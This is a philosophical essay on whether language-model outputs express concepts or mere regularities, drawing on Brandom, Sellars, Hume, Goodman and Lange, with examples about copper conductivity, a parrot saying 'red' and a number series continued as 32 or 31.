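# Conceptual content and mere regularity in the outputs of language models

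## What it takes for words to express a concept

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether the resulting sentences express concepts, as a person's sentences do, or only reproduce patterns in text people have written. For example, a user describes a lump of reddish metal with a density of about 8.96 grams per cubic centimetre and asks whether it would carry a current. The model replies that the sample is copper, so it conducts electricity. When the user asks why, the model adds that copper is a metal and that some electrons in a metal are free to move.

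One can read this as an inference. The model wrote "conducts" because it had classified the sample as copper, as a chemistry student would, and the remark about electrons gives its reason. One can also read it as a learned sequence. Thousands of textbooks and web pages put "copper" near "conducts electricity" and follow both with something about free electrons, and a program trained on them will write all three in order, whether or not any of them bears on the others. On this reading, the words are joined only by what David Hume called constant conjunction, in which one kind of event regularly follows another, with no further connection assumed. The stated reason doesn't show which reading is right, because reasons of this sort are part of the usual sequence too.

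### Predicting the next token

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The simplest kind of model is little more than a table of counts. *N-gram Language Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) builds one from 9,332 sentences that people put to a question-answering system about restaurants in Berkeley, California. In the part of the table shown here, each cell gives the number of times the word at the top came directly after the word on the left.

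| | want | to | eat | chinese | food | all occurrences of the word on the left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **i** | 827 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 2,533 |
| **want** | 0 | 608 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 927 |
| **eat** | 0 | 2 | 0 | 16 | 2 | 746 |
| **chinese** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 82 | 158 |

Dividing a count by the total for its row gives a probability: "want" follows "i" with probability 827/2,533, or about 0.33. In general, writing *C* for a count,

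P(next word | last word) = C(last word, next word) / C(last word).

Multiplying these probabilities along a sentence gives the sentence's probability. "I want English food" has a probability of 0.000031, and "I want Chinese food" has a probability of about 0.00019, about six times as high. The difference reflects what people in Berkeley liked to ask for, so even a table of word pairs contains some information about the world beyond grammar.

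However, a table of word-pair counts uses only the last word, "it", to predict what follows "The sample is copper, so it". The probability of "conducts" is therefore the same whether the sample is copper or glass. Counting longer runs of words helps, but it soon becomes impractical. As Jurafsky and Martin point out, even the entire web is too small to supply good counts for whole sentences, because people keep writing new ones.

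A transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models, replaces the counts with a computation. As Millière and Buckner (2026) explain in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, the network turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and revises that vector layer by layer. At each layer, a mechanism called attention adds information from other tokens' vectors, giving more weight to the tokens that are more relevant in the context. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", attention can add information from "class" to the vector for "it". In the copper sentence, attention can add information from "copper", even with a paragraph in between. Words with similar uses also tend to get similar vectors, so the network can give a sensible probability to a sentence that nobody has written before. A transformer therefore makes it possible for a conclusion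 to depend on a premise, but whether it does so in a given case has to be investigated.

Developers train these networks in stages. In pretraining, an algorithm adjusts the network's numerical weights over trillions of words of text to raise the probability the network gives to the actual next token. This yields a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. In post-training, developers adjust the weights further, using sample conversations and people's rankings of rival answers. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes this stage at the AI company Anthropic as reinforcing helpful, accurate and thoughtful responses and discouraging inaccurate or harmful ones. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026) says the company measures progress in pretraining mainly by how well a model predicts the next token of unseen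 text. It also says that letting a model write out its reasoning greatly increases what the model can do without improving that measure.

Some critics commit what Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy when they argue that a model cannot be reasoning because its training objective is only to predict tokens. This argument ignores post-training and treats the objective that shaped a system as a complete account of what the system does. Breeders selected greyhounds for speed, but knowing this explains little about how a greyhound's legs work. Marks and colleagues argue in the opposite direction that, to continue "What is 347 × 28?" with a correct worked solution, a model has to understand the algorithm for multiplying numbers of several digits. But a model that had met this problem in training could repeat 9,716 from memory, so the argument is persuasive only when applied to the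 vast number of multiplication problems that nobody has ever written out. Even then, the objective shows only that learning the rule would improve the model's predictions, and tests on the finished model are needed to show that it learned the rule.

### Inferential role

Inferentialism, the view that the meaning of an expression lies in its role in inference, provides a standard for testing whether words express a concept. Murzi and Steinberger (2015), in *Inferentialism*, treat logical words as the natural starting point. One may infer both "it is cold" and "it is wet" from "it is cold and it is wet", and one may infer the combined sentence from the two separate ones. On the inferentialist view, a person who infers by these rules knows all there is to know about what "and" means.

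The ambitious version of the view extends this treatment to "copper" and "red" and the rest of the language. Its best-known defender is Robert Brandom. In *Conceptual Content and Discursive Practice*, Brandom (2015) identifies the conceptual content of a claim, or what it says, with its inferential role: what it follows from, what follows from it and what it rules out. If all the yachts in the harbour are sloops, then anyone who claims that the *John B.*, a yacht, is in the harbour has committed herself to its being a sloop, whether she knows it or not. A red sky at sunset gives a sailor some entitlement, in Brandom's vocabulary, to expect fine weather, but does not commit her to expecting it, since a falling barometer may be an equally good reason to expect a storm. A man who promises to spend all of tomorrow working in his office can still say that he will drive a friend to the airport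 in the afternoon, but each statement removes his entitlement to the other.

Many everyday inferences are good because of what their words mean rather than because of their logical form. Philosophers call these material inferences. One example is "The china cup fell on the stone floor, so it broke". Most inferences of the form "A, so B" are bad, but this one is good because of what "china", "stone" and "fell" mean. Adding a premise can ruin it. If a thick rug covered the stone, the conclusion no longer follows, and the rug is called a defeater. Adding that the cup was blue or that the day was a Tuesday makes no difference. Similarly, "It is copper, so it conducts electricity" still holds if the copper came from Chile, but not if the sample is a loose powder with a coat of oxide on every grain.

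Material inference is a problem for one popular way of telling inference from association. Millière and Buckner report a proposal by the philosopher Nicholas Shea, on which an associative step ties one particular input to one particular output, as when "Curiosity killed the" leads to "cat", while a formal rule works the same way whatever its premises are about. For example, from "if A then B" and "A" one may infer "B", for any A and B. But the copper inference is good because of its particular content, so by that test alone it would look like an association even when a chemist makes it. A better test is to change the content and see what happens to the step.

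Inferentialism is one of several theories of meaning. Others start from reference, the relation between the word "copper" and the metal, or from what speakers intend their hearers to understand, and on those theories different facts about a model would matter. The inferentialist standard also has difficulties. If every inference that involves a word helped to fix its meaning, and every word is connected to every other, then understanding "measurable cardinal", a term from set theory, would require seeing that a cat is an animal. Murzi and Steinberger draw the absurd consequence that no human speaker would understand any expression. Inferentialists who want an account of understanding therefore tend to count only some inferences, though they disagree about which. Anyone testing a model also has to decide which inferences count, since a model that fails to conclude that a copper roof will turn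 green has missed an inference that many people who know what copper is also miss.

### Robustness, dependence and norms

Inferentialists also disagree about what an inferential role is. According to Murzi and Steinberger, some describe it in terms of the inferences that speakers make or would make, and others in terms of the inferences that speakers ought to make. Even the first, descriptive version covers more than actual behaviour. Block (1998), in *Semantics, conceptual role*, includes the effects that a thought would have had under different conditions. Millière and Buckner raise a doubt about language models that applies to both versions. The correlations that a model learns might amount to genuine inferential roles, or might only simulate them and lack the force of a norm.

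The copper reply raises three separate questions. The first, robustness, is whether the model keeps or drops its conclusion as it should when the conditions change. It should still conclude "conducts" if told that the sample is zinc, but not if told that it is sulphur. The second, dependence, is whether the model's internal state for "copper" caused it to reach "conducts". The third, norms, is whether any standard makes the reply correct or incorrect, regardless of what models usually write.

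The answers can differ. Suppose a machine has two units that share only the tray that holds the sample. One unit measures density and colour and prints the name of the material. The other passes a current through the sample and prints "conducts" or "does not conduct". If sulphur replaces copper, both labels change correctly, so the machine's pairs of statements are robust. But if an engineer switches off the naming unit, the other label stays the same, because printing "conducts" doesn't depend on printing "copper".

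Now suppose the engineer removes the current and adds a rule that prints "conducts" if the name contains "copper" and "does not conduct" otherwise. The conclusion now depends on the premise, but it is wrong for silver and for a crystal of copper sulphate, which has "copper" in its name but is a poor conductor.

Expressing a concept may also require being subject to norms. A pupil who guesses in an examination that sulphur conducts electricity has no reason for the answer and might have written the opposite a minute later, but the answer is still incorrect and the pupil is answerable for it. The machine's labels can also be incorrect by the standard of the people who built it, but nobody expects the machine to defend a label or take it back. Millière and Buckner describe theories on which the builders' standard might suffice, because an internal state can acquire a function from a designer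 or from a history of selection, and training may count as such a history. Brandom requires considerably more, since he holds that to assert something is to take on a commitment that others may challenge and that the speaker must then support with reasons.

### Probes and interventions

An experimenter can test robustness by changing the prompt, but testing dependence requires working on the network's internal states. Researchers have two main tools for this, probes and interventions. A probe is a small classifier that reads a property off those states. For example, to test whether a model tracks grammatical number in "The keys to the cabinet are", researchers record the network's states for many sentences with singular or plural subjects, train the classifier to tell the two groups apart, and test it on new sentences. An intervention changes a state and observes the effect on the output.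 Millière and Buckner cite an experiment in which researchers erased the information about number, and the model became worse at matching verbs to subjects. For the copper reply, one would replace the model's state for "copper" with its state for "sulphur" and see whether the model still outputs "conducts".

A successful probe shows at most that the network's states contain the information. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for studying networks internally, lists ways a probe's success can mislead. The probe may have picked up a correlated property, such as a word's frequency instead of its part of speech. Later layers may never use the information. And a flexible enough probe can score well by exploiting noise, even when the states don't contain the information.

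These worries arise in practice. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) describes trials in which a model answered wrongly, but a probe on its final layer picked out the right answer 73.9 percent of the time, 37 times the rate of chance. The probe had learned from an answer key, but it still recovered the right answer from the model's own state.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) examines a probe that separates true statements from false ones. It breaks the probe down into simpler features of the network's state, then removes some of them to see whether the model's behaviour changes. Removing features chosen for both how closely they lined up with the probe and how active they were flipped the model's behaviour in 17.6 percent of cases, nearly three times as often as removing features chosen for alignment alone.

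The opposite mismatch also occurs. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that in image-processing networks that count objects, swapping middle-layer states changed the answer, even though probes found little information about the count there. So an intervention alone can show that a state affects the answer without showing what information the state carries.

Researchers can sometimes trace a mistake to its source by using both tools together. Suppose that a model writes a plural verb after a singular subject, and that a probe classifies the model's internal state as plural. If pushing the state towards singular corrects the verb, Millière and Buckner see some evidence that the model had misrepresented the subject, provided that a theory first establishes what the state is supposed to track. Without such a theory, the experiment shows that the state caused the wrong verb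 but not that the state itself was mistaken.

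## The parrot that says "red": Sellars and Brandom on rules and reasons

A trainer teaches a parrot to squawk "That's red" whenever it sees something red. With enough practice, the parrot might be right as often as a person is, and a probe of its brain might find a state that tracks redness. Brandom (2018) argues in *Inferentialism, Normative Pragmatism, and Metalinguistic Expressivism* that the parrot is still only labelling things, not describing them as red, because it does not know, for example, that a red thing is coloured or that a red thing cannot also be green all over.

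Reliable labelling is common even among lifeless things. Iron rusts in damp air and stays bright in dry air, but nobody credits it with the concept of damp. A person can also label things reliably without understanding the label. Brandom imagines a wand that lights up whenever it points at something "grivey". Its owner finds out that doorknobs and cats are grivey and that window shades and dogs are not. She might never misapply the word and still have no idea what she had found out about the cats.

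She can infer nothing from a thing's being grivey. Brandom compares her to someone who has to clear an attic full of boxes with red, yellow and green stickers. At first he knows only that boxes with the same colour of sticker have something in common. The stickers describe the boxes for him once he learns that the owner put red on boxes to throw out, green on boxes to keep and yellow on boxes she had not decided about. Brandom takes this point from the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars, his former colleague, who wrote in 1958 that words describe objects only because they locate those objects in "a space of implications".

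The conditions for using an expression are not enough to give its meaning, which also depends on what follows from using it. Brandom's example is the pair of sentences "I will write a book about Hegel" and "I foresee that I will write a book about Hegel". Anyone in a position to assert one is in a position to assert the other. But if lightning kills the speaker tomorrow, the prediction was false, while the report of what he foresaw may still be true.

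A child who has the concept of red can infer "That's coloured" from "That's red" and, if the thing is a raspberry, "That's ripe". She will take "red" back if someone convinces her that the thing is green all over. If asked how she knows, she can answer that she is looking at it in daylight. The parrot can do none of this, and learning more labels would not help. A bird that squawked one word at red squares and another at red circles would have mastered compound labels but still could not infer anything from them.

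People can still infer from the parrot's squawk that something red is nearby, as they could from a photocell. When John says that the traffic light is red, his hearers can make the same sort of inference from the fact that he spoke, but they can also use what he said as a premise and conclude that the cars on this side should stop. Brandom does not much mind if people call the parrot's label a concept, as long as they do not then credit the parrot with the conclusions that John's hearers can draw.

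### The space of reasons

The child's answer about daylight matters because it gives a justification. In *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956), Sellars asks when a person who says "This is green" expresses knowledge. He considers the proposal that the person need only tend to say this when, and only when, looking at something green in standard conditions. Sellars rejects this proposal, which would make an observer a kind of thermometer, in two steps.

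A report that expresses knowledge must have authority. The proposal can supply some, since other people can infer from a reliable speaker's "This is green" that something green is there. But the speaker must also recognise this authority. He must know that his saying "This is green" is a reliable sign of green things, and which conditions are standard. So nobody can know by observation that even one thing is green without knowing a good deal else. In section 36, Sellars concludes that to call a state knowledge is to place it in "the logical space of reasons", where people justify their claims or could if asked, rather than to describe it empirically.

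This looks circular. A man could learn that his colour reports are reliable only by drawing on earlier observations, and to make those he would already have to know that he was reliable. Sellars answers that the early episodes need not have been knowledge when they happened. A man can remember saying "green" in front of lawns and limes as a boy, and can now use those occasions as evidence of his reliability, though the boy could not.

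This is still a high standard for knowledge. By this test, a three-year-old who says her cup is green does not know that it is unless she can think about how reliable her own reports are, which many people will find hard to believe. But a child who fails the test may well grasp that green things are coloured and that a green cup is not red.

### Into language, within it and out again

In *Meaning as Functional Classification*, Sellars (1974) later listed three kinds of pattern that every language needs. A driver approaching a junction shows all three. She sees the light and thinks "The light is red", which Sellars calls a language entry transition, from perception into language. She then thinks "So I have to stop", a move within language. Finally, she thinks "I will now brake" and presses the pedal, which is a language departure transition, from language into action.

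The parrot makes a single entry move, saying "red", and no moves after it. It also lacks what Sellars considers by far the more important part of the pattern, the combinations of utterances that speakers avoid. If Tom utters "It is not raining" but is seriously prepared to add that it is raining and it is not raining, then he has made the noises without saying that it is not raining.

Gauker (2025) objects that Sellars never clearly explains what these moves and transitions are. The objection has some force. In the 1974 paper, Sellars describes moves within language as a speaker's tendencies to produce sentences "in patterns of valid inference" and to avoid patterns that break logical principles. The idea of a tendency is clear enough, but the word "valid" already assumes a difference between good and bad patterns, and that difference still needs explaining.

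The difficulty becomes pressing if the trainer also teaches the parrot to follow "That's red" with "That's coloured", never to squawk "That's green" at the same object, and to peck at fruit after squawking "That's ripe". The bird then has something resembling each of Sellars's three kinds, and its sentences come in the right order, as a language model's do in the reply about copper. Whether the bird is inferring anything depends on what makes such a step correct, apart from the trainer's reward.

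### How anyone could begin

Sellars's paper *Some Reflections on Language Games* (1954) refutes the natural suggestion that the steps are correct because they follow rules, and that children learn a language by learning to obey its rules. To obey a rule, rather than just happen to do what it requires, one has to understand it. A rule for the word "red", such as "Say 'red' of red things in good light", is itself a sentence, in a language that can talk about words. So a child would need to know that language before she could learn her own. But she would have to learn its rules too, which would take a third language, and so on, so she could never start.

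Ludwig Wittgenstein's version of the regress does not depend on a language for stating rules. Even a person with the rule in front of her has to understand it correctly. If that means following a second rule for interpreting the first, the second rule needs interpreting too.

We cannot escape by saying that to follow a rule is only to behave as the rule requires, because then, as Sellars remarked in 1956, thunder would follow a rule by coming after lightning. He needed something between obeying a rule and merely matching it, and he found it in what he calls pattern-governed behaviour, which has a pattern because of the pattern. Nobody has to intend the pattern, which is there because something reinforced the behaviour that fitted it and extinguished the behaviour that did not. Sellars compares this to the dance of bees. No bee aims at the right figure, but bees dance it today because natural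 selection favoured dances of that form. No similar process explains why thunder comes after lightning.

With children, parents do the selecting. Sellars describes their part by distinguishing how things ought to be from what someone ought to do. A church clock ought to strike on the hour. The clock cannot obey this rule, but the rule implies that its keeper ought to wind it and set it right. Rules about how things ought to be apply to people too. One ought to feel sorrow for a friend whose mother has died, though sorrow is not an action that anyone can decide to perform. In the same way, a child's "This is red" ought to occur in front of red things and not green ones. Her parents understand this and conclude that they ought to praise some of her utterances and correct others. She comes to speak as she ought to because they act on this conclusion, so the rule helps explain her speech before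 she has any idea of it.

O'Shea (2018), in *Inferentialism, Naturalism, and the Ought-To-Bes of Perceptual Cognition*, draws on Sellars to address a standing problem for inferentialists. People report colours without inferring them from anything, so a theory that explains meaning by inference must also explain why those reports are correct or incorrect. A rule about how a child's responses ought to be can cover both such reports and inferences.

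Sellars insists that inferring never becomes obedience to a rule, even in adults. He compares two men who both go from "All men are mortal" to "No non-mortals are men". Jones infers the second sentence directly from the first. Smith reasons that anyone entitled to the first sentence is entitled to the second, that he is entitled to the first, and that he may therefore state the second, which he does. Both men produce the same sentences in the same order, but Smith has reasoned about what he may say and has not inferred the second sentence from the first. If every inference required reasoning like Smith's, his own reasoning would require it too, and the regress would return.

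Language must involve more than pattern-governed behaviour, since bees have that too. Sellars adds a range of connected patterns and says that the learner in time becomes able to train others. She starts to think about words as well as things, and criticises other people's speech and finally her own. He allows that a beginner's words can already have meaning while they are only regular in the right ways, but the people around her know what the regularities are for. This account doesn't explain the first speakers. Parents who reason about how a child ought to speak already have concepts, and the first such parents had no one like that to teach them. Natural selection can produce a pattern without a trainer, as it did in bees, but it remains unclear how any creature became able to treat a performance as wrong.

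### Two ways to continue a series

Brandom takes up that problem in *Making It Explicit* (1994). Hattiangadi explains in *Making it Implicit* (2003) that Brandom wants to avoid the mistake of treating all norms as explicit rules, which leads to the regress, and the opposite mistake of treating a norm as just a regularity in what people do.

A school exercise shows what is wrong with regularities. A teacher writes 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 on the board, a pupil copies the numbers and carries on, and the next number she writes is 31. If she was doubling, she has made a mistake. But the same five numbers answer a question about circles. Mark *n* points on the edge of a disc, join every pair with a straight line, and count the pieces. The largest number of pieces one can get is

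1 + *n*(*n* − 1)/2 + *n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)(*n* − 3)/24.

| *n* | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **doubling** | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
| **pieces of the disc** | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 31 | 57 |

By the rule about discs, 31 is right and 32 would have been the mistake. The five numbers on the page do not favour either rule. Nor are these the only two candidates. For any number *c*, the formula

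2^(*n* − 1) + *c*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)(*n* − 3)(*n* − 4)(*n* − 5)

also gives 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, because one of the brackets is zero in each of the first five places. In the sixth place it gives 32 + 120*c*, which is 33 if *c* is 1/120, and any other number one likes for a suitable *c*. A longer record would not help. If the pupil had doubled correctly a thousand times, a formula with a thousand brackets would fit everything she had written and go its own way afterwards.

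The same is true of words. Everything a speaker has called "red" was red, but it also fit the description "red if seen before next January, and otherwise blue". Brandom concludes that no stretch of past behaviour has a single regularity, so nothing in it could make the next performance correct or incorrect. He calls this the gerrymandering objection, after the practice of drawing electoral boundaries to get the result one wants.

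### What the pupil would have written

The record contains only what the pupil did, but she also has dispositions, or settled tendencies to respond in certain ways, and these cover numbers she will never write. (Sellars emphasized the link between such claims about what would happen and laws of nature.) Two pupils who have written the same five numbers differ if one would continue with 32 and the other with 31. Perhaps that difference settles which rule each is following.

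Brandom answers with a point that Saul Kripke had made familiar in his book on Wittgenstein, that people have dispositions to make mistakes. Suppose a pupil who is trying to double numbers would write 31 for sixteen every time. If her disposition fixes her rule, 31 is the right answer for her, and she cannot make a mistake at all.

Someone who favours dispositions can reply that she has more than one. If the teacher gives her two piles of sixteen counters and asks her to count them all, she will cross out the 31, whereas a pupil who was thinking of discs would draw a circle and defend it. They can argue that her readiness to correct herself shows that she was doubling, and makes 31 an error by her own standard. This would settle the matter in an ordinary classroom. But people also correct right answers into wrong ones, so someone who favours dispositions has to say which corrections count.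 They could choose the corrections she would make when rested and attentive, but even then people consistently miss some mistakes. If they choose only the corrections that lead to the right answer, they assume the standard that dispositions were supposed to explain.

### Keeping score

Brandom looks for the standard in how speakers treat one another. He compares conversation to a game in which every player keeps score of each speaker's commitments and entitlements.

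Suppose Ana opens a delivery of tiles and tells Ben they are red. Ben now treats her as committed to the tiles being coloured and not being green, whether or not she has thought about either. He also treats her as entitled to her claim, since she is looking at the tiles, and he can repeat it to the builder on her authority. Then Ana adds that the tiles are the same colour as the lawn. The two claims are incompatible, meaning that commitment to either rules out entitlement to the other. In Ben's score, she has therefore lost her entitlement to both until she takes one back. Carl keeps a different score. He knows that the hall where Ana is standing has a red lamp, so he never thought her entitled to say what colour the tiles were.

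The content of "The tiles are red" is then, roughly, a function from any score before someone asserts the sentence to the score that ought to hold afterwards. Understanding the sentence means knowing in practice how asserting it ought to change the score. The parrot's squawk doesn't change the score. It may change what Ben believes about the room, but it gives him nothing to hold the parrot responsible for, and the parrot keeps no score for him.

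Brandom gives six relations among commitments and entitlements, three about content and three about the social side of the practice. He claims that if a community's practices have all six, we could map its talk onto our own well enough to converse with its members. He calls this claim bold and open to refutation.

### John, Emma and the stick

Ana and Ben already have a language. To explain where norms come from, Brandom has to describe scorekeeping among creatures without one, so he imagines a community of early hominids who have norms but no concepts yet. They treat a performance as incorrect by punishing it, for example by beating the offender with sticks or keeping him away from a gathering.

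Hattiangadi argues that this account fails the test Brandom set for other accounts. In her example, John points at something and makes the sounds "that's red", and Emma becomes disposed to punish him in some circumstances and not in others. Some time later she hits him. She may have been holding him to "that's not blue" or, equally, to "that's not grue", where "grue" is Nelson Goodman's invented word for things that are green if someone examines them before a certain date and blue otherwise. Emma's blows are one more finite series, and they fit both commitments. Brandom cannot appeal to the blows she would strike in other circumstances, because he has ruled out dispositions. Nor can he say that she has "not blue" in mind, because by hypothesis she cannot yet think, and if she could, her thought would need its own standard of correctness.

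Hattiangadi considers several replies on Brandom's behalf. One is that the hominids can perceive what is correct. But then correctness would have to exist before anyone treated anything as correct, whereas Brandom holds that people create norms through their own attitudes. Another is that we supply the standard when we interpret the hominids. An anthropologist might reasonably do this with a distant people, but the hominids are a fiction meant to show how norms could arise before anyone could state them, so their norms cannot depend on our interpretation. A third is that Brandom takes norms as basic and explains the rest of language in terms of them. Hattiangadi grants that most of his book could rest on that assumption, but she objects that he promised an account that meets Wittgenstein's challenge, and taking norms as basic does not meet it. Others have also criticized *Making It Explicit*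 on this point; *Brandom on the sources of normativity* counts the book's first chapter among its most unsatisfactory parts.

The last of these replies seems to be the best one available. But if norms are basic, Brandom can describe a practice with norms in detail, but he can't say what would bring a new kind of creature under them. Hattiangadi thinks instead that Brandom dismissed dispositions too quickly, and that his theory is really a sophisticated theory of dispositions. If someone can show how dispositions allow for error, Brandom's account of commitments and inferences can be based on them.

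The argument from finite records also threatens to prove too much, because it applies to people as well as parrots. Everything Ana has ever said about red things, together with every correction her parents made, is a finite record that fits both the ordinary rule for "red" and endlessly many deviant ones. If that were enough to show that a speaker means nothing in particular, the same would be true of every human. Almost everyone takes this as a sign that something beyond the record settles what people mean, but they disagree about what it is. Until that is resolved, nobody can fairly use the argument against animals or machines alone, and it remains open whether training could put a language model under norms.

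The original parrot draws no conclusions from "red", so it lacks the concept whichever theory of norms is right. The parrot with the longer training is harder to judge. Brandom would ask whether anyone, including the bird, treats its squawks as claims it has to answer for. A dispositional theorist would need to know what the bird does in cases the trainer never covered, such as whether it still squawks "That's red" at a white tile under a red lamp after seeing someone switch the lamp on.

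## Coins in a pocket and a cat that lost a leg: accidental and lawlike connections

Anyone who has been near a fire expects flames to be hot. In the eighteenth century, David Hume asked where this expectation comes from, since nobody can see anything in a flame that makes heat accompany it. People have only experienced flames and heat together many times. Goodman (1983), in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*, summarises Hume's answer as a theory of habit. After enough of these experiences, a person who sees a new flame thinks of heat, and the idea that the two necessarily go together comes from feeling pushed from one thought to the other.

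On Hume's account, the necessity that people attribute to flames is a fact about people. A language model also passes from "copper" to "conducts" after long exposure to the pair, so it has at least something like the habit. But Hume's account also requires that the learner feel the transition. Wu (2026), in *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes*, argues that for Hume this feeling supplies the idea of necessity, and that correct predictions alone do not show that a learner has it. Wu leaves open whether a model that learns only from text feels its own transitions. Correct answers to questions about copper will not settle that.

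The main criticism of Hume was that habit might explain why people make predictions but could not justify them. Goodman complained instead that Hume overlooked the many regularities that produce no habit. A chemist who finds that one piece of copper conducts electricity has some reason to expect the same of the next piece. But someone who learns that one man in a room is a third son has no reason to expect it of the next man, and little reason even after meeting five third sons in a row.

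### Silver coins and copper handles

Goodman also used the coins in his pocket as an example. Suppose that all of them are silver. This generalisation has no exceptions, and he can check it by emptying his pocket, but it gives him no reason to say that the penny on the table would have been silver if it had been in his pocket. "All copper conducts", by contrast, covers copper that nobody has tested or ever will, and it has consequences even for things that are not copper. Lange (1999), in *Laws, Counterfactuals, Stability, and Degrees of Lawhood*, gives the example of a handle that would have conducted heat if it had been copper.

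Philosophers call claims about what would have happened in such cases counterfactuals. Unlike an accidental regularity, a lawlike one supports counterfactuals. We can't tell the two kinds apart by grammar, because both of these sentences have the form "All *F*s are *G*".

Lange shows that the contrast between accidents and laws is less simple than it is usually made out to be, because accidental truths can also hold under many hypothetical changes. Suppose that all fifty pears on a tree are ripe today. Philosophers would call this an accident, since no law of nature is about that tree. Yet a fifty-first pear would have been ripe too, because it would have had the same sun and rain. The pears would also have been ripe if Lange had worn a different shirt, though not if the spring had been cooler. An accidental truth can even hold under a change that would make a law fail. Suppose that all the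 wires on a table happen to be copper. If copper had been an insulator, a law of nature would have failed, but the wires would still have been copper.

Lange therefore rejects the idea that laws simply hold across a wider range of cases than accidents do. He proposes, roughly, that the laws are the truths that would still have held under any supposition consistent with the laws. This looks circular because it uses the laws to pick out the suppositions, so Lange takes any set of truths and asks whether they would all have held under every supposition consistent with that set. A set containing only "The pears are ripe" fails, because a cooler spring is logically consistent with the pears being ripe but would have kept them from ripening. Lange holds that the set of all the laws passes.

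We therefore learn little about whether a speaker understands a conclusion by counting the changes it survives. Someone gives "ripe" too wide a range if they think the pears would have been ripe whatever the weather, and too narrow a range if the shirt makes them doubt that the pears would have been ripe.

### Laws in the meanings of words

Brandom (2026), in *On the Way to a Pragmatist Theory of the Categories*, credits Kant with seeing that Hume was wrong to assume a person could know exactly what "copper" and "conducts" mean and still wonder whether anything connects them. Kant was thinking of Newton's mechanics, in which force equals mass times acceleration. Nobody can first learn what "force" and "mass" mean and then find out that this law relates them. Someone who gives up the law is using at least slightly different concepts. Kant concluded that a law states a rule for reasoning with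 the words it contains, and that these rules help give the words their content.

Sellars applied this idea to descriptive words in general. *Concepts as Involving Laws and Inconceivable Without Them* (Sellars, 1948) begins with a distinction from the American philosopher C. I. Lewis. "Every *A* is *B*" can mean that every existing *A* is *B*, or that any *A* one could think of would have to be *B*. Lewis held that the second, stronger claim is true only when *B* follows logically from *A*. On this view, neither meaning fits "Copper conducts electricity" well, because it is not a truth of logic but seems to be a stronger claim than "The coins in my pocket are silver".

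To distinguish lawlike connections from accidental ones, Sellars associates each language with a family of possible worlds. The laws hold in every world of the family, although logic alone does not guarantee them, and each basic descriptive word plays a different part in them. He anticipates the objection that a word's meaning cannot depend on the facts, and replies that it does, but only on facts that hold throughout the family. The fact that the coins in the pocket are silver concerns one world among many, so it contributes nothing to the meaning of "coin".

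Sellars makes a similar case about rules of inference in *Inference and Meaning* (1953). Brandom reports that Sellars lists six views of material inferences such as "It is copper, so it conducts electricity". On one view, they are logically valid arguments with a premise left out. On the most dismissive view, they are only associations that imitate inference, "concealing their intellectual nudity with stolen 'therefores'". Critics of language models now say much the same about the word "so" in a model's reply. Sellars takes the view furthest from the dismissive one, that material rules are as essential to meaning as the rules of logic.

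His reason is that counterfactual claims depend on material rules. A cook who says that a wooden spoon would have burned her hand if it had been copper is relying on a rule that lets her infer "gets hot" from "copper", and no rule of logic permits that inference. Without material rules, she could list which spoons had burned her, but she could not say what the others would have done.

This also suggests that the inferences that fix a word's content are those that would hold even in cases that never arise. By this criterion, even the fact that copper roofs turn green is part of the content of "copper", so people who have never noticed it understand the word less fully. Brandom is happy with that result, and remarks that an ornithologist understands the word "icterid", the name of a family of American birds, much better than he does. Sellars even accepts that chemists who discover a law about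 copper improve the concept as well as learning about the metal.

Philosophers who explain meaning by reference will object that a man who thinks copper is an insulator has a false belief about copper, which he could not have unless he had the same concept of copper as everyone else. Sellars can answer that if the man also thought copper was a gas and grew on trees, it would be hard to say his beliefs were about copper at all. There is no obvious point between those two cases at which a mistake about copper turns into a different concept.

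Brandom adds that part of being able to draw a conclusion is being able to tell, in practice, many of the changes that matter to it from the many more that do not. A woman who concludes that milk is sour after three days in a warm kitchen will reconsider if her son tells her that it is unopened long-life milk, but not if he tells her that he has moved a chair. She has never listed the facts that would change her mind, and the list would be endless. If she had to rule out every possible change before concluding anything, she would never conclude that the milk is sour. But if no information could make her reconsider, it would be odd to call what she did an inference.

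Once she can do that, it takes little more to say "It would have been fine if it were long-life milk". Modal words such as "would" and "must" let her put into words what she was already doing when she thought about the milk. Brandom therefore holds that anyone who can use ordinary descriptive words already knows how to do everything needed to use modal ones. Small children talk about milk long before they can say "would have been", and on his view, learning the grammar gives them a way to express an ability they already have. He does not say how many changes a speaker has to get right, and if understanding comes in degrees, there may be no such number.

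How a language model handles "milk" and "sour" when the circumstances change matters more than whether it uses "would have" fluently. Such fluency is weak evidence because a model can learn the typical surroundings of modal words as it learns those of any other words.

### Laws as summaries

Hume's modern followers deny that flames are necessarily connected to heat, or copper to conduction. Callender (2023), in *Humean Laws of Nature*, describes the view most of them hold, which goes back to John Stuart Mill and Frank Ramsey and is best known in David Lewis's version. A complete record of everything that ever happens might list each particle's position at each moment, along with its mass and charge. A great many generalisations would be true of this record, and some of them, taken together as axioms, would summarise much of it briefly. On this view, the laws of nature are the axioms of the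 summary that best combines simplicity with information, and they describe what happens without making it happen.

This view can still distinguish the coins from the copper. No solid gold sphere is a mile across, and neither is any uranium sphere. The sentences stating these facts differ by only one word, but the fact about gold is an accident, whereas uranium is too unstable for such a sphere to exist. A follower of Hume can say that the sentence about uranium follows from quantum theory, which is part of the best summary, and that the one about gold doesn't follow from anything so central. On Lewis's theory of counterfactuals, we decide what would have happened if the handle had been copper by considering possible worlds in which it is copper and which otherwise closely resemble ours. The handle conducts in worlds that keep our laws, and keeping those laws is an important resemblance, while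 keeping the contents of a pocket all silver adds very little.

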